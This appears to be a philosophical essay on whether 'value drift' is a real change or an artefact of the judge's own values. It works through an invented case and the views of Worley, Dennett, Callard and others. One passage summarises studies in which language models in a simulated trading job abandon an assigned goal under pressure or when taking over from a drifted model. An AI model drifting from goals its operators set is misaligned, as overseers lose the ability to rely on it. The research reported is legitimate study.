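# Is Value Drift Real, or Only Change Seen from a Fixed Evaluative Viewpoint?

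## What it means to say that values have drifted

People's priorities change over a lifetime, and those of whole societies change over generations. People call such change "value drift" when they see it as a slow movement away from something. For example, when a student who gave a tenth of her income to charity becomes a parent who gives nothing, her old friends may say that her values have drifted. The phrase appears in writing about artificial intelligence, among people who worry about keeping their own altruistic commitments, and in arguments about the long-run direction of culture. But anyone who says that values have drifted is judging the change by their own values. This raises the question of whether drift exists independently of that judgment, or is only how change looks to someone whose own values have stayed the same.

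*Valuing* is the act, or the standing disposition, of treating something as worth wanting, protecting or caring about. A person's *values* are the things they value, together with the priority they give each one when those things conflict. Because priorities can change, someone can care about the same things for forty years and still end up with different values.

### One person at two ages

Marta, an invented person, cares about helping strangers (H) and about her family (F). At 20 she gives H a weight of 0.7 and F a weight of 0.3. At 40 the weights are reversed. At both ages she faces the same two options. Option A, a post with an aid organisation abroad, yields 10 units of help to strangers and 2 units of good to her family. Option B, a job near home, yields 3 and 8. An option's score is the sum of each amount multiplied by its weight.

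| Option | H | F | Score at 20 | Score at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.5 | 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5 |

A woman is offered the same two jobs, A and B, at 20 and again at 40. She takes A the first time and B the second, though she has learned nothing new about either job. This is a *choice reversal*, which means choosing differently between the same options at two times, with the same beliefs about them.

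A person's values can change without reversing her choice. Let *w* be the weight on strangers, so that family gets 1 − *w*. Option A then scores 2 + 8*w* and option B scores 8 − 5*w*, which are equal when *w* is 6/13, or about 0.46. If Marta's weight on strangers had fallen only to 0.5, she would still have taken A, by 6.0 to 5.5, and a friend who saw only her choices would have noticed no difference. She could also switch from A to B without any change in values. Suppose her weights stay at 0.7 and 0.3, but she discovers that the post abroad would do strangers only 5 units of good. A's score drops to 4.1 while B's stays at 4.5, so she takes the job near home.

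### Three claims in one sentence

"Marta's values drifted" combines the claims that her values changed, that they changed by a certain amount, and that the change was a loss. The first claim is about *value change*, a difference between what someone values at one time and at another, whether good or bad. *Value drift* is value change described as a gradual departure, usually unintended and usually unwelcome to the speaker. The word "drift" conveys the loss more through its tone than through its literal meaning.

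The claims need different support. To show that Marta's values changed, one compares them at two times. To say how much they changed, one also needs a scale, and more than one is available. For example, her weight on strangers fell by 0.4, which is 57 per cent of its earlier value, while her weight on family more than doubled. To call the change a loss, one needs an *evaluative standpoint*, the set of values someone uses to judge what is better or worse. Marta's values at 20 are one such standpoint, her values at 40 are another, and her sister's may be a third.

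Refuting one of these claims need not refute the others, but refuting the claim of change refutes them all, because if nothing changed, there is no amount or loss to discuss. Proving that the loss exists only from the standpoint of Marta at 20 does not show that her choices never reversed, and proving that no scale is the right one does not show that the distance was zero. An argument against the loss is easily mistaken for an argument against the change.

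### Where the phrase comes from, and what people mean by it

An early use of the term dates from December 2008, in an online debate between the economist Hanson and the AI theorist Yudkowsky about how quickly a machine intelligence might improve itself. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) described a machine that rewrites itself haphazardly. Its rewrites are improvements on balance but "may introduce value drift". Eventually it can guarantee the results of its rewrites, and from then on its values stay frozen. Yudkowsky instead wanted a machine that would never make a change to itself that might alter its values. Drift in this setting resembles an engineering fault, and the standpoint for judging it is hardly in doubt, because drift is any departure from what the builders intended.

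That is less clear when the phrase is applied to humanity's descendants. Hanson had written that it was acceptable, if not ideal, for their values to deviate from ours as ours deviate from our ancestors'. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel likewise expected human values to keep changing as they always had. Nesov (2010), in *Value Deathism*, compared this attitude to that of people who believe death is unavoidable and so talk themselves into finding it good. Nesov argued that a future governed by other values would be worse by ours, and that slow change would lead to the same result as sudden change. One commenter objected that "not OK" and "business as usual" are both value judgements, and asked why Nesov dismissed only the second. Another pointed out that people may already want later decisions to respond to what is learned later, in which case following present values requires some change.

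Hanson now treats drift as a problem, though of a different kind. His university page names cultural drift as the underlying cause of the worldwide fall in fertility, and on the blog *Overcoming Bias* he warns that civilisations may keep falling and rising unless people find new ways to drive adaptation. In this case, a society drifts over generations. Its members need not change their values, since the young can replace the old, so no one has to undergo anything quite like Marta's choice reversal.

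In effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can, the phrase took on a much narrower, personal meaning. *Empirical data on value drift* (Savoie, 2018) defined drift as people becoming less motivated over time to do altruistic things, which excluded switching from one good cause to another. Savoie sorted 38 contacts from a first year in the movement by roughly how large a place it had in their lives. Of 16 people at about 50 per cent, 9 were still there five years later. Of 22 at about 10 per cent, 8 were still there, and nobody had moved from the lower group to the higher. The occasions for drift included leaving university for work, changing cities, marrying and having children, so Marta's case would fit the pattern. Savoie was assessing personal acquaintances, and most of what Savoie could observe was conduct. A fall in donations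 may reflect weaker motivation, or the same motivation with higher living costs.

*A qualitative analysis of value drift in EA* (Jurczyk, 2020) suggests that members of the effective altruism movement think drift is most likely in humanity at large, less likely in their own community and least likely in themselves. Jurczyk suspected this might be overconfidence.

Other definitions are more neutral. EA Forum's *Value drift* page, on the movement's main discussion site, counts any change in the values of an individual or a community, and allows that drift can be desirable because people may grow wiser. LessWrong's *Value Drift* page, on a forum devoted to rationality and AI, covers both people and AI systems and adds that the change often goes in ways nobody originally intended. (Among the posts it lists is Gordon Seidoh Worley's *Let Values Drift*, of June 2019, which finds the whole worry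 confused.)

If Marta's weight on strangers had instead risen from 0.3 at age 20 to 0.7 at 40, these definitions would classify the change differently. It would count as drift under the EA Forum page's definition, as the original fall did, but not under Savoie's. Under LessWrong's wording, the answer would depend largely on what Marta had meant to become.

Researchers who measure drift in language models have to define it with a formula, which makes their choice of definition unusually easy to see. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances on topics such as immigration during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Their "drift magnitude" is the probability of a stance (support, neutral or oppose) at a later point in training minus its probability at an earlier one. When they trained one small model on real conversations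 between people and chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. Training the same base model on synthetic instructions raised it by only 0.01, while the probability of support rose by 0.15. The sign of the drift magnitude shows whether a stance became more or less likely, but not whether the change was good.

Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, used a measure that ignores even the direction of a shift in values. They studied groups of models that read one another's answers, using 56 values from the Schwartz Value Survey, a questionnaire about human values. They pushed one member of a group towards an extreme on a value, then divided the absolute size of the shift in the group's final answers by the size of the push.

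Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, counted only movement away from a goal as drift. They gave a model a goal in a simulated stock-trading job, such as keeping the portfolio's carbon emissions low, and then exposed it to messages that favoured profit. If the model put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable stocks in an undisturbed run and 60 per cent under pressure, the drift score was 0.2. If it did better under pressure, the score was zero. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models from 2025. Most now held to the goal under pressure, but many began to drift when they took over partway from a weaker model that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues also scored each step separately, so a model could drift and then return to zero, whereas the earlier score accumulated over the run.

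For Marta's weight on strangers, the signed measure gives −0.4 and the absolute measure gives 0.4. The one-sided measure, with helping strangers as the goal, also gives 0.4, but it gives 0 if her life is run backwards. This measure assumes that moving away from the goal is a loss. That is reasonable enough in the trading experiment, where the experimenters assigned the goal and could say what counted as leaving it, but nobody assigned Marta her goal.

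### The puzzle

The suspicion that drift lies in the eye of the beholder fits into a short argument:

1. Every judgement that values have changed comes from someone who is engaged in valuing.
2. No valuing is neutral.
3. So no judgement that values have changed reports a neutral fact.

The first premise applies even to the table of Marta's scores, because somebody had to choose strangers and family as its headings. An observer who cared only about whether she looks after people who need her might have used a single heading and found no change in her between the two ages.

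The second premise rests on *self-endorsement*, the tendency of a set of values to rate higher than its rivals when judged by its own standards. At 20, Marta has a reason to want to have the same weights at 40, because they will lead her to A. At 40, she has the same kind of reason to be glad that they changed. The move to B is a loss by her earlier weights and a gain by her later ones.

The conclusion may not follow. People with a stake in a question sometimes answer it correctly, so the argument needs a further reason why they could not do so here. The argument is most persuasive against the judgement that Marta's change was a loss. It is much less persuasive against the judgement that she took A at 20 and B at 40, which a clerk with no stake in the matter could confirm from her employment records. Against judgements about the size of the change, its persuasiveness is somewhere in between.

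There are six main answers to the question of what, if anything, is real in value drift. They do not all conflict, because some are about the change in values and others are only about how that change is judged.

- Drift exists only in the description: what occurs is valuing, moment by moment, and talk of "her values" moving is *reification*, which means treating a pattern or an activity as if it were a separate thing.
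- Value change is an ordinary fact about a mind, much as the loss of a skill is, and it remains one whoever happens to be looking.
- Only circumstances change, while Marta's deeper values stay fixed, a view that has to reckon with *underdetermination*, the situation in which the same evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations.
- Drift is relative to a frame, as motion is, so that Marta's values moved relative to those she held at 20 and there is no further question of whether they "really" moved.
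- An independent standard separates drift from progress, one candidate being a person's *idealised values*, or what that person would value after full information and careful reflection.
- Drift is change with a certain kind of cause, so that a blow to the head might produce it where a good argument would not, even if both left Marta with the same weights.

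## The view that drift exists only in the description

The fullest defence of the first answer is Gordon Seidoh Worley's LessWrong post *Let Values Drift*. Worley, who writes about AI safety, Buddhism and the theory of knowledge, was puzzled that other people worried about drift. A change in values seemed good to him, if anything, because it reflected new evidence and more time to think. He suspected that people who feared such change had misunderstood what values are. The post is hard to follow, and Worley admits in it that he is a little lost in his own reasoning, but the argument can be reduced to six steps.

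### From habits to maps

1. A value is not a thing that a person has. Someone who "has" altruism as a value is in the habit of valuing altruistic acts.
2. The noun "values" is a summary, which people draw up afterwards from many separate acts of valuing.
3. A summary changes only because the things it summarises change. So values "drift" only in the sense that drawings of the continents drift over geological time.
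4. What changes is a person's actions. But to say that they have changed, someone must compare them from a stable viewpoint outside the moment of acting.
5. A single act of valuing, taken by itself, contains no change.
6. People form their ideas of value and of change by valuing, so those ideas are not neutral. Valuing makes its own products look like fixed points that someone could lose.

Worley concludes that value drift is in the map but not in the territory, LessWrong's terms for someone's picture of the world and the world itself. He writes that changes in patterns of action "exist but are not real". He later explained to a commenter that, in his usage, a thing exists if a mind can tell it apart from other things, while reality is whatever is there before any mind makes such distinctions.

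Step 1 comes from a model of the mind based on control theory, the study of systems that correct themselves by feedback. A thermostat, for example, senses a room's temperature, compares it with a setting and turns the heating on or off. Worley treats the brain as a hierarchy of such systems, in which valuing something means sensing it and sending the signal "good". When a person who values altruism does something that fits the pattern "benefits others", the brain registers the fit as good. This makes similar acts more likely, and with repetition they become a habit. Worley leaves open why a particular pattern registers as good.

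On this account, Marta habitually favoured strangers at 20, and by 40 that habit had weakened and another had grown. The weights that fall from 0.7 to 0.3 are a summary made by whoever drew up the table, and they do not correspond to any quantity inside her.

Worley's comparison to continents is strange because continents do move. Africa and South America are separating by a few centimetres a year, and an accurate map has to change with them. If values are like the drawings on a map, then acts of valuing are like the continents, and changes in the drawings may accurately record real movement. Worley partly accepts this, since he allows that talk of drift means something as long as the speaker keeps the underlying phenomena in mind. He therefore needs steps 4 to 6 to show that the underlying movement is not real either.

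### Doing without the noun

The first two steps have respectable support. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), the American philosopher John Dewey started from the verb "to value", which he said covers both prizing something (holding it dear) and appraising it (working out what it is worth). People do both at particular times and in response to particular needs, and neither activity requires a further object called a value. Dewey still thought facts could bear on valuing. He regarded it as observable behaviour, and he expected people to revise what they prize as they learn what it requires and where it leads.

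W. V. Quine pointed out in *Word and Object* (1960) that people do things for the sake of their children, but nobody can say how many sakes a child has, or whether two parents acted for the same one. He proposed treating "for the sake of" as a single phrase rather than looking for sakes. Values can be similarly hard to count. For example, it is hard to say whether Marta's concern for strangers is one value or a bundle of kindness, fairness and duty.

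Quine's remedy of removing the noun does not remove the change. "Marta's values changed" becomes "Marta ranked the post abroad above the job near home at 20, and below it at 40," which still describes a change without mentioning values. Similarly, a limp is only a way of walking, not an object a person owns like a coat, yet it can get worse over a winter, and a physiotherapist can measure by how much.

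The noun "values" has caused more serious trouble in sociology. *On the Other Side of Values* (Martin and Lembo, 2020) points out that Western philosophers of action did without "values" as an abstract plural for about 2,200 years. German philosophers took the term from economics in the nineteenth century. Early American sociologists still used it for concrete things that people care about, as Romeo cares about Juliet. Then Talcott Parsons, a leading mid-twentieth-century American theorist, persuaded much of the field to treat values as abstract, shared beliefs that guide conduct. This added a third kind of entity, besides people and the objects they care about, to sociologists' explanations of what people do.

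The concept of values explained less than sociologists had hoped. In the 1940s the economist Gunnar Myrdal reported that white landowners in the American South earnestly praised honesty and also bragged about cheating Black people. Martin and Lembo describe two ways in which sociologists have tried to rescue values from such cases. Some made values so abstract that, like proverbs, they could fit almost any conduct. One can cite "look before you leap" for waiting and "he who hesitates is lost" for acting. Others defined a person's values as whatever makes that person do what they tend to do. Martin and Lembo object that by this standard a rock that rolls downhill has values too.

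They are right that explanations in terms of values can be empty. If Marta's friends infer a stronger attachment to her family only from her taking job B, they cannot use that attachment to explain why she took it, because they would be describing the same fact twice. But the criticism also applies to Worley, because defining values as habits or patterns of action comes close to the rolling rock example.

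Martin and Lembo propose replacing values with interests, which are a person's ties to particular objects that the person attends to and invests something of the self in. But over twenty years, Marta's ties to strangers could loosen and her ties to her family could tighten, so the change of vocabulary gives no reason to think that what it describes stays the same.

A commenter on Worley's post thought that step 1 proved far too much. Worley had asked whether anyone can grab altruism, or find it in the mind cleanly separated from other thoughts. The commenter replied that nobody can, but that the same is true of abstract properties in general. Worley answered that some abstract properties are more real than others. Colour, he said, corresponds quite neatly to the behaviour of light, whereas the concepts in a book depend heavily on a reader, though he didn't call even those totally unreal.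 His answer is sensible, but it means we can no longer settle the question by grammar. If reality comes in degrees, we have to find out how closely talk of a person's values matches what goes on in that person, and this may differ from case to case.

One can also accept that values are reifications and still think they serve a purpose. *Contra hard moral anti-realism* describes them as reifications of rules of thumb that reliably make experience better in the long run. A rule of thumb has a history and a use, and if it stops working, a person may well replace it.

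### Change and the single moment

Worley is right that Marta's decision at 20, considered alone, does not show that she will decide differently at 40. He then describes valuing as a momentary act that "cannot drift or change", because nothing can change within a single moment, and he takes this as a reason to think that value change is not real.

In the fifth century BCE, Zeno of Elea used the same reasoning against motion. At any instant, an arrow in flight is at exactly one place, so it is not moving at that instant. If it is motionless at every instant of its flight, it never moves.

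Bertrand Russell answered Zeno that to move is just to be at different places at different times. Motion is a relation between instants, so no single instant contains it or needs to. Zeno wrongly assumed that whatever is missing from each instant must be missing from the whole period.

Value change can work in the same way. Suppose Marta's weight on strangers falls evenly between the ages of 20 and 40. At age *t* it is

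*w*(*t*) = 0.7 − 0.02(*t* − 20).

At 31 the weight is 0.48, and option A beats option B by 5.84 to 5.60. At 32 the weight is 0.46, and B beats A by 5.70 to 5.68. Each year she decides using a definite weight, which doesn't change within the decision. The rate of change, −0.02 a year, describes how each year compares with its neighbours, but she still ends up in a different job.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Change and Inconsistency*, the philosopher Graham Priest rejects Russell's account, calling it the "cinematic" view because it makes motion resemble a series of stills in a film. Priest asks how the arrow can move forward over a collection of instants if it doesn't advance at any of them. Mathematicians can assign a length to a collection of points that individually have none, but Priest thinks this doesn't solve the puzzle. Defenders of Russell reply that change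 is a comparison between times, so it is a mistake to look for it within a single instant. According to the entry, Zeno's argument is the most resilient of the three that Priest uses.

Priest holds that a moving object is, at a single instant, both at a place and not at it. This would not help Worley, because change occurs whether a single moment can contain it, as Priest thinks, or cannot, as Russell thinks. To conclude that nothing changes, one would have to accept Zeno's argument in full, which would rule out the motion of arrows and continents as well as change in values.

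The Buddhist philosopher Dharmakirti, in the seventh century, and his commentator Dharmottara argued that nothing persists through time, because one thing cannot have incompatible properties. They held that what looks like a lasting thing is a series of momentary ones. On this view, Marta is a series of momentary Martas, and the early ones favour strangers while the late ones favour family. No lasting Marta holds these values, but those at 20 still differ from those at 40.

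Some changes are only in the description. A boy becomes a brother when his mother has a second son, though nothing else about him has to change. The philosopher Peter Geach called this "Cambridge change", after Russell and other Cambridge philosophers who had defined change as a difference in what one can truly say of a thing. Suppose Marta kept the same weights all her life while her sister came to care more and more about strangers. Her sister might stop seeing Marta as generous and start seeing her as selfish, though Marta had not changed. Worley's view fits that case well but fits the original case badly, because there Marta herself chooses differently.

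This leaves the stable viewpoint of step 4. Someone has to compare Marta's choices to find that they changed, but the comparison does not require a judge whose own values stay fixed. The same encyclopedia entry describes a simple detector of change over time, which splits the signal from a single light-sensitive cell in two, delays one half, and subtracts it from the signal that arrives a moment later. The result is zero if the brightness has stayed the same and nonzero if it has changed. The detector has to keep working between the two readings, and somebody had to decide to measure brightness and not, say, colour, but the change in brightness it detects is real.

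### Patterns that observers infer

Worley could accept all this and reply that an observer only infers the pattern in a series of choices, and he counts inferred things as part of the map.

Daniel Dennett examined this kind of inference in "Real Patterns" (1991). One of his examples was the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell's next state depends only on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. One arrangement of five "on" cells, called the glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. No cell moves, and gliders are not part of the rules. Yet someone can often predict what will happen in a distant corner with far less work by tracking gliders than by computing every cell.

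Dennett proposed that a pattern in data is real if the data have a description shorter than a complete listing, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. The pattern can be imperfect, which he illustrated with pictures of the same black and white bars under varying amounts of random noise. The bars were easy to see in some pictures and had vanished in the noisiest.

Suppose Marta receives the same two offers every year from 20 to 40, and her weight on strangers falls evenly as before. She takes A twelve times and then B nine times. "A through 31, then B" is shorter than a list of her 21 choices, and the difference would be far greater over a few hundred choices. If she had taken A at 35, the summary would need an exception but would still be useful. But if her choices had looked like coin tosses, there would have been no shorter description, and the claim that her values drifted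 would have been false, whatever her friends thought. If the pattern existed only in the observer, her choices could not make that claim false.

Dennett also allowed that two observers may pick out different patterns in the same data. One may prefer a simple description with many errors and the other a complicated one with few, and there may be no further fact about which of them is right. This partly supports Worley's view. The single heading "looks after people who need her" fits Marta at both ages, but nobody could use it to predict which job she takes. How many values she has, and where one ends and the next begins, may depend on the describer, but her switch from A to B does not.

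In a later debate about maps and territories, a critic used the same game to challenge Worley. The critic imagined creatures living on the grid and asked whether one of them could be right that a complete list of the cells existed, even though no creature could ever see it. Worley replied that the creature must not assume the list exists, but could treat its existence as a hypothesis and become almost certain of it. By the same standard, Marta's friends should be able to treat "her values changed" as a hypothesis and test it against her next decision.

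The contrast between map and territory also hides the fact that people act on their maps. *The Map Is Part of the Territory* raises the objection that a map and the person holding it are both things in the world. Marta's picture of herself as someone who helps strangers is one map. While she believes in it, she may accept a posting she would otherwise refuse, and when she stops believing in it, one influence on her choices is gone.

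### The problem of the criterion

In step 6, Worley turns from the thing described to the people describing it, using an ancient sceptical difficulty called the problem of the criterion. *The Problem of the Criterion* (Worley, 2021) gives the example of someone who wants to know whether a sandwich is exactly three inches tall. To rely on a ruler, the person needs to know that the ruler is accurate and that human eyes can be trusted to read it. Every method of checking seems to need a check of its own. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm expressed the problem as two questions: what do we know, and how do we decide whether we know it? It seems that nobody can answer either question without first answering the other.

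Chisholm saw three possible responses. A particularist accepts some particular facts without proof, a methodist accepts a method without proof, and a sceptic accepts nothing. Worley adds others, such as revising beliefs and methods in light of one another until they fit together. He favours a humble pragmatism, in which people assume what serves their purposes because they have to assume something. In his view, no knowledge is better or worse until someone has chosen a purpose by which to judge it.

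The circularity is stronger for values. When a commenter asked why anyone should treat all values as equally good, Worley answered that people can only decide which values are better by valuing. He thinks the problem begins even earlier, because people have already sensed and judged something by the time they put it into words. In the post he compares valuing to an agent inside the mind that pursues its own goals and has shaped a person's goals before the person knew of them. On this view, it is unsurprising that people see their present values as fixed points in danger of drifting away.

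This may well explain why people worry. But it does not show that they are wrong to worry, just as the fact that love makes parents anxious does not show that their children are safe. The same explanation also covers Worley's own liking for change, since that must be a product of valuing too. (Whether people can judge changes in their own values reliably is a further question, and partly one for psychologists.)

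The commenter abramdemski objected that Worley's account of the problem of the criterion runs several problems together: how to answer a sceptic who demands certainty, how to deal with justifications that seem to go on forever or in a circle, how people and animals in fact come to know things, and what people ought to believe. Someone who confuses these may take a proof that one is insoluble as a proof about the others. Worley conceded that he had confused the problem of the criterion with a deeper uncertainty that he thinks affects all knowledge. He also said that when he wrote the essay, he could not see how anyone could know things without being able to justify them formally.

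The same mixture weakens step 6. Worley moves from a factual account of where judgements about drift come from to doubts about whether they describe anything real. If the difficulty is that nobody can justify a criterion without assuming something, it affects "Marta's hair has gone grey" as much as "Marta's values have changed", so it cannot show that values are special.

They might still be harder to know about than hair. In *Review of Fundamental Uncertainty*, the pseudonymous critic TAG argues that some subjects are much more uncertain than others, and that ethics is among the most uncertain because nobody can simply see what is good. In Marta's case, the loss is uncertain in this way, but her change of job is not.

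Worley has since expanded the larger theory into a book, *Fundamental Uncertainty*, whose thesis is that the truth people can know depends on what they care about. A reviewer agrees that what people know depends on where they direct their efforts, but denies that truth therefore depends on what they care about. In Marta's case, friends who care about foreign aid will probably notice her change first, and friends who never think about it may not notice at all, but her employment records are the same for both groups.

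In *The Origin of Uncertainty*, Worley adds that what people care about is not arbitrary, because it derives from the goals of survival and reproduction that evolution gave them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that valuing is a pure act to which change cannot apply. If evolution produced human valuing, that valuing had a beginning, and creatures came to value things their ancestors had not.

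### Whether to let values drift

Worley advised the effective altruism movement to let members drift. They had come to value its aims because of conditions in their lives, he wrote, and "if those conditions change so be it." He expected that the movement would probably gain a new member for every one it lost. He also appealed to people's autonomy, arguing that most readers would be troubled by incentives to keep racists racist despite evidence against their views, and should be equally troubled by incentives to keep altruists altruistic despite contrary evidence.

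Another commenter called the argument from conditions vacuous. Every value has causes, so having causes cannot show whether a value is worth keeping. To get from the causes to the advice, Worley would need a further premise, such as that a value is not worth protecting if events could have led the person to a different one. That premise is itself a value judgement, and it would leave no values worth protecting, because events could have turned out differently for all of them. The commenter was content to have been lucky in the values that evolution produced, and compared this to winning a race, after which nobody agonises over the worlds in which someone else won.

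Worley replied that he had not meant to say what people should do. Opposing drift just seemed strange to him, and the simplest explanation he could find for it was attachment to present values and fear of impermanence. He added that he would not consider any value worth preserving against drift, since minds adapt to their conditions or perish. But he did not think all values are equal, because believing that would be "to give up being a mind altogether".

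The commenter has the stronger argument. "Let them drift" is advice, and so is telling readers what they should find troubling, and advice needs a standard. The appeal to adaptation needs one too, because a person may prefer death to a change that would help them survive. The comparison with racists depends on contrary evidence, which is missing from some of the cases that worry people. Marta, for example, reversed her choice without learning anything new about either job. If a good argument had changed her mind, many who fear drift would not object, since they care about her idealised values rather than what she happens to want at the moment.

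Worley's appeal to causes raises a difficulty, because he argues in *No Causation without Reification* that people's idea of one event causing another also depends on reification. If being a reification makes drift unreal, then causation is unreal too, and he can no longer use the conditions that "caused" people to become altruists to explain why altruists change. If he can still talk about causes because such talk is useful and tracks something, his opponents can talk about drift for the same reason.

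Another commenter compared the post to the claim that arguing is pointless in a deterministic world because people will change their minds anyway. Arguing is one of the things that change their minds. In the same way, a person's efforts to steer their own values are part of how those values develop. If Marta at 25 had arranged to spend every summer with an aid organisation so that she would go on caring about strangers, her plan would have been another of the conditions on which, according to Worley, her values depend, rather than an outside restraint on some natural process.

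Worley replied to this commenter that he had eventually become less confused about values. He still found something unnecessary in the worry about drift and thought he could now make a better argument, but he had other projects. His later work on values took a different direction. In *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, he argued that values grow out of valence, the felt goodness or badness of experience, drawing much of his case from the philosopher Peter Carruthers. In *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, Worley (2020) treated values as inputs to a person's decision process and called for research into their structure. On that model, Marta's values changed if the inputs at 40 differed from those at 20, and a researcher who understood the process well enough could in principle check whether they did.

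## The view that value change is an ordinary fact about a mind

Worley later suggested that a researcher could in principle check whether the inputs to Marta's decisions had changed. This idea is close to the second answer to the puzzle, that a change in someone's values is a fact about their mind, much like losing a fear of dogs, whether or not the change is welcome.

### What valuing consists of

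The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in the essay "Valuing" (2010), argued that valuing something is more than wanting it or believing it to be good. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, sets out Scheffler's account in four parts. A person who values something

- believes that it is good,
- is emotionally sensitive to it, for example by being upset when it comes to harm,
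- tends to see it as a reason to act, and
- tends to experience these responses as warranted.

Belief alone is not enough. Callard believes that opera is valuable, but says that people who know her would be mystified if she went all the way to Germany to hear some. Someone who values opera might make the same trip at great expense, and nobody would be puzzled. Feeling and action are not enough either, because people can be strongly drawn to things they think badly of. A gambler who longs to be rid of the habit has the excitement and the motivation, but does not approve of them. (Scheffler applied the fourth part only to the feelings, and Callard extends it to the belief and the motivation.)

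All four parts can be understood as dispositions, or tendencies to respond in certain ways when the occasion arises. A glass is fragile even while it stands in a cupboard, and an opera lover still values opera while asleep. On this reading, the word "values" refers to more than a series of separate acts, because a disposition lasts from one act to the next and can weaken in between.

A fear of dogs is a similar bundle, which may include the belief that dogs bite, a pounding heart and a habit of crossing the road. A therapist can record each of these in January and again in June by asking what the patient expects a dog to do, taking the patient's pulse and seeing how close to a dog the patient will stand. The therapist can find that the fear has gone without sharing it or thinking it foolish.

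The same kind of record is possible for Marta. An observer could ask what she thinks about helping strangers, notice whether news of a famine upsets her, and see how she spends a free week. The observer's own values need not distort the record, and someone who thought foreign aid was a waste of money could produce the same one. The record does include Marta's approval of her own responses, but the observer only has to write that down, not share it.

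On this account, it can be unclear whether someone still holds a value, because they can lose some parts of the bundle and keep others. Suppose that Marta at 40 still believes in helping strangers and would approve of herself if she did more of it, but famines no longer upset her and she never acts. Her relation to charity would then be like Callard's to opera. Callard thinks that in a true valuer the parts inform one another, so that someone's understanding of why a painting is good draws on the pleasure they take in it. By that standard, Marta no longer values helping strangers. Someone with a looser standard might say that she values it less. That person and Callard could agree about all of Marta's beliefs, feelings and actions and still disagree about whether to call this valuing, just as people can agree on how much hair a man has and disagree about whether he is bald.

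### Ammann's argument that values are malleable

If values are dispositions, it would be surprising if they never changed. In the LessWrong post *1. Premise one*, Ammann (2023) argues that human values change and that a realistic account of people has to allow for it. Ammann distinguishes three kinds of change. A person may replace a value, as Anna does when she comes to care about animals and stops eating meat. They may add one, as Bob does when he comes to value compassion while still valuing courage. Or they may refine one, as Clara does when her idea of honesty grows from not saying false things to not deceiving people in other ways. Marta's case doesn't fit any of these neatly, since she cared about strangers and family at both ages and only the priority changed.

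Ammann's main argument starts from the limits of human minds. Nobody is born with a complete picture of what the world might contain, so people sometimes meet situations they have never considered and have no attitude towards. To cope, they must form an attitude, and Ammann concludes that doing so always involves a change in values.

That conclusion is too strong. A thermostat set to 20 degrees can work at that setting in weather it has never been exposed to. Similarly, someone who cares about suffering may wonder for the first time whether lobsters feel pain, and use that existing value to decide how to treat them.

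The argument works better where a person's existing values give little guidance, as two episodes from Callard's life show. Callard gave up vegetarianism after visiting relatives in Hungary, because refusing their food conflicted with being a good guest. She already valued hospitality, and that guided the change. But when she began a doctorate in classics, she could only have said that she wanted something like "a fulfilling life". She worked through thousands of pages of translation and gradually came to care about the texts and feel grateful to the scribes who had copied them. Callard calls this second process *aspiration*, in which a person works to acquire a value they can't yet fully appreciate. Ammann treats aspiration as evidence that values are malleable, along with experiences such as becoming a parent, which can change people in ways they could not have imagined.

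Ammann uses the example of a child who hates violence to answer the objection that children already have their adult values in a hidden form, which growing up only reveals. The child might become a pacifist, or decide that a strong state with a monopoly on force is the best way to limit violence. If the outcome depends on what the child experiences, the adult values were not there from the start. If the outcome was fixed all along but nobody could have known it, the hidden values don't help anyone predict what the child will become.

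Ammann also requires that a genuine change could have gone another way. That seems unnecessary, because a change in values can be inevitable and still be real. Losing milk teeth is a real change, for example, even though it happens more or less on schedule.

Another objection is that only shallow values change. A person who likes chocolate wants the yellow box because they think it contains some, and loses interest on learning that it is empty, but still likes chocolate just as much. Ammann accepts that such cases exist and that some values are much harder to change than others. Both points are compatible with malleability. Malleability is threatened by the stronger claim that every apparent change is like the yellow box case, with some deeper value that always stays fixed.

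Social scientists have polled people at various ages for decades to find out whether their values change, and this has proved harder than it sounds. A commenter on the post thought such polling would settle the question well enough.

### Asking the same people three times

People may answer the same question differently at different times because, for example, they misread it, have just watched the news, or never had a clear opinion and make one up on the spot. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tried to separate lasting changes from such fluctuation using the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey interviewed three groups of people three times each, about two years apart. Kiley and Vaisey examined 183 items on attitudes and behaviour, including views on abortion, trust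 in other people and church attendance.

They compared two models of what happens between interviews. In the *active updating model*, people adjust their previous position, and the adjustment lasts until something changes it again. In the *settled dispositions model*, people have a baseline that formed before the study began, and events may push an answer away from it, but the effect wears off.

Suppose a man rates the importance of helping strangers at 8 out of 10 in the first interview and at 4 in the second. Both models can explain the fall, but they predict different answers in the third interview. If he has updated, the best prediction is his latest answer, 4, and the earlier 8 doesn't improve it. If he is settled, the two answers are equally good clues to his baseline, so the best prediction is their average, 6. Telling the models apart therefore takes at least three interviews.

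Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one equation, in which *y*₁ and *y*₂ are a person's first two answers:

predicted third answer = *α* + *β*[*φy*₂ + (1 − *φ*)*y*₁]

The number *φ* is the share of the prediction that comes from the second answer. It is 0.5 if everyone is settled, and it rises towards 1 as lasting changes become more important. The number *β* measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and is 0 if people answer at random. The constant *α* accounts for any shift that everyone shares.

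The researchers found no evidence of updating for 75 of the 183 items. Most estimates of *φ* lay between 0.5 and 0.6, so the second answer was usually only slightly more informative than the first.

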